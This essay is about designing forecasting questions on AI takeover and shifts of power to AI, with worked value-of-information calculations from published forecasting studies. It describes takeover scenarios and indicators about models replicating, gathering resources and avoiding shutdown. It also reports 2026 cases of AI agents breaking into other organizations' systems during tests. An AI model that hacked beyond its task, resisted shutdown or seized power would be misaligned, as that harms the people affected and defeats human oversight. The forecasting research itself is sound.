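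Two people can get around part of this with a loan. The one who thinks extinction is more likely borrows $100 now and repays a larger amount in ten years if everyone is still here. At 5% interest, the fair repayment is about $163. If the borrower thinks extinction within ten years is 9% likely, it rises to 163 / 0.91, or about $179. That belief adds about one percentage point to the annual interest rate, which is hard to distinguish from what a lender would charge for the risk of default. The loan is much more informative about someone who puts the risk of extinction at 80%.

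Takeovers that leave people alive give somewhat better incentives, because somebody could collect the winnings. But a winner in C might find that money buys very little of what matters, and the rulers in F might not let a website announce their takeover. Even without a takeover, most adults who answer a question about 2100 today will die before it resolves.

Scoring forecasters against their peers' answers doesn't depend on anyone surviving a takeover, because the peers can answer this year. But it rewards people for predicting the group's answer. If everyone expects the others to say 1%, even someone who privately believes 20% has a reason to say 1%.

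### A directive that came after release

A real event tested one of the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria almost immediately. In the survey that closed on June 10, 2026, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert also gave it a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

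On June 12, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive did not restrict their release, and the institute ruled that it didn't meet the criterion.

Some panelists who expected a late date had argued that governments typically regulate how people deploy and use AI, not whether companies publish it, and the directive fits their argument well. A forecaster who correctly expected the government to intervene within weeks but overlooked the word "release" would still lose points for a high 2026 forecast if no other restriction arrived in time.

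The institute was right to apply the rule as written, since changing it after the event would have been unfair to everyone who had read it carefully. A looser question about whether a major government would restrict access to an AI model on safety grounds would probably have resolved as yes two days after the survey closed. But the resolver would have had to decide whether an export control on foreigners is a safety measure. A ministry banning one chatbot from its office computers could also have counted, though that is not really what the panelists were trying to forecast.

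## Writing questions that track what matters

A question writer can avoid part of the trade-off between strict criteria and loose wording by asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Each can have fairly strict criteria because no single question has to capture everything that makes a shift of power good or bad.

### Five linked questions

The draft below describes the world on December 31, 2060, which is soon enough that many people who answer today could see the result. The panel has 15 members from at least ten countries, and at least ten members must agree for the question to resolve yes.

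| Topic | Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Do AI systems that no human directs make most decisions about how the world uses its armed forces, energy and investment? | The panel |
| Consent | Did governments representing two-thirds of humanity knowingly approve who holds power now, and would most adults approve it again? | The panel, from public records, and a survey in at least 50 countries |
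| Welfare | What share of humanity died in the worst five-year period since 2026, did AI cause the deaths, and what is the average life evaluation? | UN population figures, the panel (for the cause) and the World Happiness Report |
| Reversal | Could the public replace whoever or whatever holds power within a year, without more than 1% of people dying? | The panel, using the results of practice exercises |
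| Concentration | Do 100 or fewer people have the final say over most of the world's armed forces? | The panel |

The consent question applies only if the answer on power or concentration is yes.

The power question needs a rule for D, where people officially decide but always follow the AI's advice. Here, a decision counts as the AI's if people routinely approve it without seriously considering alternatives. D then counts as a shift of power, though not necessarily a bad one. For E, a mind that developed step by step from a particular person counts as human, so a merger alone isn't a shift of power. This makes E easy to classify, but the questions would miss a merger that people accepted only to keep their jobs, unless it lowered their life evaluation.

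"Knowingly" means that governments told the public the change might be permanent. In C, the answer on consent is no if lawmakers gave AIs property rights without anyone mentioning that AIs could end up running the world. The survey serves the same purpose as Greenblatt's regret test and, like that test, can mislead if AIs have manipulated people into approving.

The welfare question uses numbers so that people don't have to agree on a threshold beforehand. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies and a 4% chance that more than half does, readers can use whichever threshold they care about.

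Reversal is the hardest of the five to judge, because people may not know whether they could manage without AI until they try. Governments could test this on a small scale, for example by running a ministry or a power grid without its AI systems for one week a year. A successful test wouldn't show that the AIs would accept a permanent change, but it would give the panel some evidence.

The table shows what the five questions would record in each of the example futures.

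| Future | Power | Consent | Welfare | Reversal | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI kills everyone | Yes, if the AIs survive | No | Everyone dead | No | No |
| B. Violent takeover, many survive | Yes | No | Many deaths, survivors' lives vary | No | No |
| C. Peaceful takeover by wealth | Yes | Probably not | Few deaths, life evaluation may hold up | Probably not | No |
| D. Humans defer to AI advisers | Yes | Yes | Good | Depends on whether people keep the skills | No |
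| E. Humans and AI merge | No | Not asked | Probably good | Probably | No |
| F. Permanent rule by a few | No | No | Depends on the rulers | No | Yes |
| G. Collapse, then recovery | No | Not asked | Many deaths | Yes | No |
| H. Humans in charge, but miserable | No | Not asked | Low life evaluation | Probably | No |

The hypothetical forecaster from the first section would give a 30% chance to a shift of power (A, B, C and D, assuming that the AIs in A survive), with people consenting in half of those cases, and a further 4% to concentration. Readers can then add up the cases they consider bad, so she doesn't have to guess what an interviewer means by takeover.

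### Agreeing on 8% for opposite reasons

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ana gives a shift of power to AI a 40% chance and thinks 20% of such shifts would be bad. Ben gives it a 10% chance and thinks 80% would be bad. Both put the chance of a bad shift at 8%:

0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

Ana and Ben would give the same answer to a survey that asked only about a bad takeover. But Ana gives a 32% chance to a shift of power that goes well, and Ben gives it 2%. She might want governments to prepare for a careful handover, while he would want them to prevent one. If power had clearly passed to AI by 2045, her probability of a bad outcome would rise to 20% and his to 80%.

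The other linked questions could show why they disagree about whether a shift would be bad. If Ana expects something like D and Ben expects something like B, they'd give very different answers on consent and deaths. But if they both expect C, they might give the same answers to everything, even though she thinks C would be fine and he thinks it would be a disaster. Evidence about AI could eventually settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second.

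### What a near-term indicator is worth

Most people don't want to wait until 2060 to find out whose forecasts were better, so researchers look for near-term indicators, questions that settle within a few years and whose answers should change a forecast of the long-run outcome. The cruxes in the 2023 study were mostly near-term indicators. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all with a 2030 deadline.

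A useful indicator must have a real chance of resolving either way, and the answer must matter. If an AI killed thousands of people, many forecasts would change, but someone who is sure this won't happen by 2030 doesn't expect to learn much by asking about it.

The study's value of information combines the two. Let U be the long-run outcome, C the event that the indicator tracks, and P a forecaster's probability. Then

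VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much accuracy someone should expect to lose by forecasting *b* when the right probability is *a*:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b)),

with logarithms to base 10. It is zero when *a* and *b* are equal, so an indicator that wouldn't change the forecast either way has no value.

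Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a participant who puts existential catastrophe at 25% and an indicator event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's forecast falls to 6.1%. The forecast if it doesn't happen follows from the other three numbers, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 25%:

(0.25 − 0.2 × 0.061) / 0.8 ≈ 0.297.

So the forecast either drops to 6.1% or rises to 29.7%. The drop has a KL of about 0.054 and the rise about 0.0025, which gives

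VOI = 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013.

The researchers compared this number with the maximum possible, the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the maximum is about 0.244, so the indicator is worth about 5% of it. The best indicators scored roughly the same. When the researchers picked the most valuable question for each participant, the median was 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% in the skeptic group.

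The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the formula alone gives the change from 15% to 18% a KL of about 0.0015, roughly nine times as much as the other. The order reverses only if we divide by the value of the crystal ball, which is the maximum possible and is far lower for someone who is already nearly certain. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% is then worth about 5% of the maximum, and the change from 15% to 18% about 0.8%.

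Some popular topics were worthless as indicators. The median person in each group would learn nothing about existential catastrophe from knowing whether US economic growth averages at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government requires tests of AI systems before deployment.

Each group's most valuable question resolving by 2030 was about whether people like them would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers wouldn't change their forecasts at all.

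### Whether an answer brings people closer

An indicator can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as before. The study's value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. It starts from a measure of their disagreement,

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a),

which combines what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. Then

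VOD = D(a, b) − g × D(a₁, b₁) − (1 − g) × D(a₀, b₀).

Here *a* and *b* are the current forecasts, *a₁* and *b₁* are the forecasts if the event happens, and *a₀* and *b₀* are the forecasts if it doesn't. The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so *g* is a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds converted back into a probability. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

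The indicator that did best for typical pairs was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for catastrophic risks. The numbers below come from Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, who were the median pair on this question.

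| | Now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 31.5% |
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 15% |
| Gap, or combined chance | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points | 22.2% |

The value of discrimination is 5.35% of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report that it should shrink to about 21.5 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a slightly smaller effect:

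0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7.

Either way, the best indicator in the study would remove only about a point of disagreement, and that figure depends on using the combined 22.2% chance of a yes. Yael's two possible forecasts, weighted by her own 31.5% chance of a yes, average 22.9%, which is where she started. She should therefore expect the gap to stay the same on average. The combined chance gives a narrower average gap only because Blake's lower estimate makes a no more likely, and a no makes Yael less worried. If the answer is yes, they end up about eight points further apart.

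Ana and Ben both start at 8%, but they would end up 60 points apart if they learned that power had shifted. Their combined chance of a shift is about 21%, so the expected gap after finding out is about 13 points and the value of discrimination is negative. This looks like a bad question for settling arguments, but it's a very good one for learning what people believe, because it shows that their agreement on 8% was a coincidence.

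Something similar may explain a strange result in the 2023 study. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if world output in some year before 2070 reached at least 115% of its previous peak. Ten became more worried about existential catastrophe, eight became less worried and four didn't change their forecasts. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that AI this useful would also be dangerous. If the researchers had asked about power and welfare separately, most of the 22 might have agreed that extreme growth makes a shift of power more likely, and disagreed only about what happens next.

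### Scoring indicators against a different outcome

The rankings above use extinction or a million-year collapse as the long-run outcome. Jhrosenberg said a little extra data suggested the best indicators would be much the same if the outcome were the death of 60% of humanity. The choice of death toll may therefore not matter much, but this doesn't show that the same indicators would be good for predicting a shift of power.

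Suppose the hypothetical forecaster considers whether a major economy will let AI systems own companies by 2030, an indicator that no study has tested. She gives it a 10% chance. If it happened, her 2% forecast of extinction wouldn't change, so the indicator is worthless for forecasting extinction. But her forecast of a shift of power would rise from 30% to 50%, because C would look much more likely. For forecasting a shift of power, the indicator would be worth about 1.6% of the maximum, more than most questions in the 2023 study were worth to the median person in either group.

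### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried a more systematic way to find indicators. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that would change their estimate a lot and that they considered at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event had already happened. These events form a tree in which each branch is a possible development and later events depend on earlier ones.

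The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen. The table shows the questions that scored highest.

| Event | By | Average share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
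| AI systems restrict the money, votes or movement of many people in a country | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The researchers compared the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. The best of those ten scored 0.28%, and nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

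The popular questions may not be very hard to beat, since nobody designed them to predict extinction. The averages also come from only eight people, so one unusual forecaster could shift them a lot. The researchers note that their experts were all highly concerned about AI while the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so differences between the two groups could come from their views on risk or from how they forecast.

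The question about restricting people's money, votes or movement is particularly interesting for anyone who wants to predict a shift of power. The answer is yes if AI systems in a country do any of the following by 2030:

- freeze assets that affect at least 1% of the population, or 0.5% of GDP, for more than a year;
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election;
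- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months;
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months;
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

None of these events requires anyone to die, but the superforecasters still thought the question was one of the best indicators of extinction risk. The summary of the criteria doesn't specify whether a government that ordered its AI to do these things would count. If it would, a yes could point toward F instead of an AI takeover, so a question writer should record who gave the orders.

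### Two indicators and the events of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests, and they paused some training and testing in response. Two of the 2023 indicators seem to cover this kind of event, but it is unclear whether anyone has formally ruled on either. Both remain open until 2030, so neither can resolve to no before then.

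The indicator on dangerous abilities requires an evaluator to conclude that models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Models must demonstrate all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has shown that it can hack, and perhaps that it can gain access to resources. It hasn't necessarily shown that it can make a detailed plan to copy itself or resist people who try to turn it off. If its developers stop it easily once they notice, that is some evidence that it can't avoid being shut down.

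An official report on a break-in would therefore be enough for a yes only if it reached a conclusion on all three. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group, would decide whether an evaluator's goals were close enough to METR's. If evaluators disagreed, an expert panel would try to determine what most of them believed.

The indicator on shutting down a power-seeking system is easier to satisfy. A developer has to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after the AI does something on a list. The list includes hacking on its own initiative, opening or taking over a bank account, manipulating people into acting for it, and evading its developers' attempts to restrict it. The leading companies' models surely cost more than $10 million, and breaking into an outside organization looks like hacking.

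The answer could still depend on how a resolver reads "autonomously" and "disable". If the developers had told an agent to practice hacking and it attacked the wrong target, a resolver could decide either that it acted on its own initiative or that it took its instructions too far. Stopping every running copy of a model might count as disabling it, but pausing training for two weeks and then continuing destroys little, if anything. The researchers didn't name a resolver for this question, which participants answered in about ten minutes, so it isn't clear who would choose between these readings.

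A yes would also be less informative than the 2023 forecasts suggest. The median concerned participant put existential catastrophe at 30% if this event happened and about 18% if it didn't, while the skeptic medians were 0.20% and 0.12%. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, some participants may have imagined a company struggling to shut down an AI that resisted, and others a minor event that met the criteria only technically. Someone who had a dramatic shutdown in mind has no reason to move all the way to their conditional forecast after a routine pause.

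James, one of the skeptics, raised a similar objection to the indicator on dangerous abilities. He pointed out models might have the three abilities only weakly, and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants even said a yes would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### What the extra questions cost

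Resolving the linked set of questions takes more judgment than resolving a question about a death toll. Published statistics can settle only part of the welfare question, and the panel must decide nearly everything else. If the panel gets each of four difficult rulings right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Readers should therefore check the individual answers before drawing conclusions from the whole pattern.

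More questions also create more chances for people to contradict themselves. Someone might give a shift of power a 30% chance, say that 20% of shifts would be bad, and then put the chance of a bad shift at 10%, although the first two answers imply 6%. Indicators cause the same trouble. If a participant gives catastrophe a 1% chance, an indicator event a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if the event happens, the forecast if it doesn't happen works out as

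(0.01 − 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = −1.25%,

which is impossible. The 2023 researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for being incoherent. A survey could check for this automatically and ask people to revise their answers, although some might then change whichever number is easiest.

Other inconsistencies are harder to detect. One question in the 2023 study was about two AI disasters within three years, the second deadlier or more expensive than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast of 25%. One of them said 90% and another 6%. The extra time may have improved their answers, or people may have no stable opinion about such a specific future.

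Forecasters can interpret "if this happens" in a conditional question in two ways. Suppose the US government passes strict AI rules by 2030. A forecaster could consider only the effect of the rules, which might make her less worried. Or she could also consider what must have gone wrong for the government to pass them, which might make her more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants did the latter. Question writers should specify which interpretation they want, and readers should not take a higher forecast of risk given regulation as a claim that regulation is harmful.

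All of this takes time. The 33 short questions in the 2023 study would take 5.5 hours at ten minutes each, and the four longer ones another four hours. McCaslin and colleagues also say the main drawback of their method is how much labor it requires. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and possibly using language models or paid crowds to help produce and filter questions.

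The five topics in the linked set contain eight questions. Adding three indicators brings the total to 14, because each indicator adds two questions, one on its own probability and one asking for a new forecast of a shift of power if the indicator event happens. Volunteers answering a general survey about technology are unlikely to give the fourteenth question as much thought as the first.

Researchers could instead ask everyone about power and two of the other four topics, chosen at random for each person. With 400 respondents, about 200 would answer on each of the four topics. Only about 67 would answer on any particular pair, such as consent and reversal, so it would be harder to tell whether people who expect a willing handover also expect to be able to undo it. A survey with room for only two topics could use power and consent, which would separate D from the takeovers in A, B and C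 but miss the misery in H and the deaths in G.
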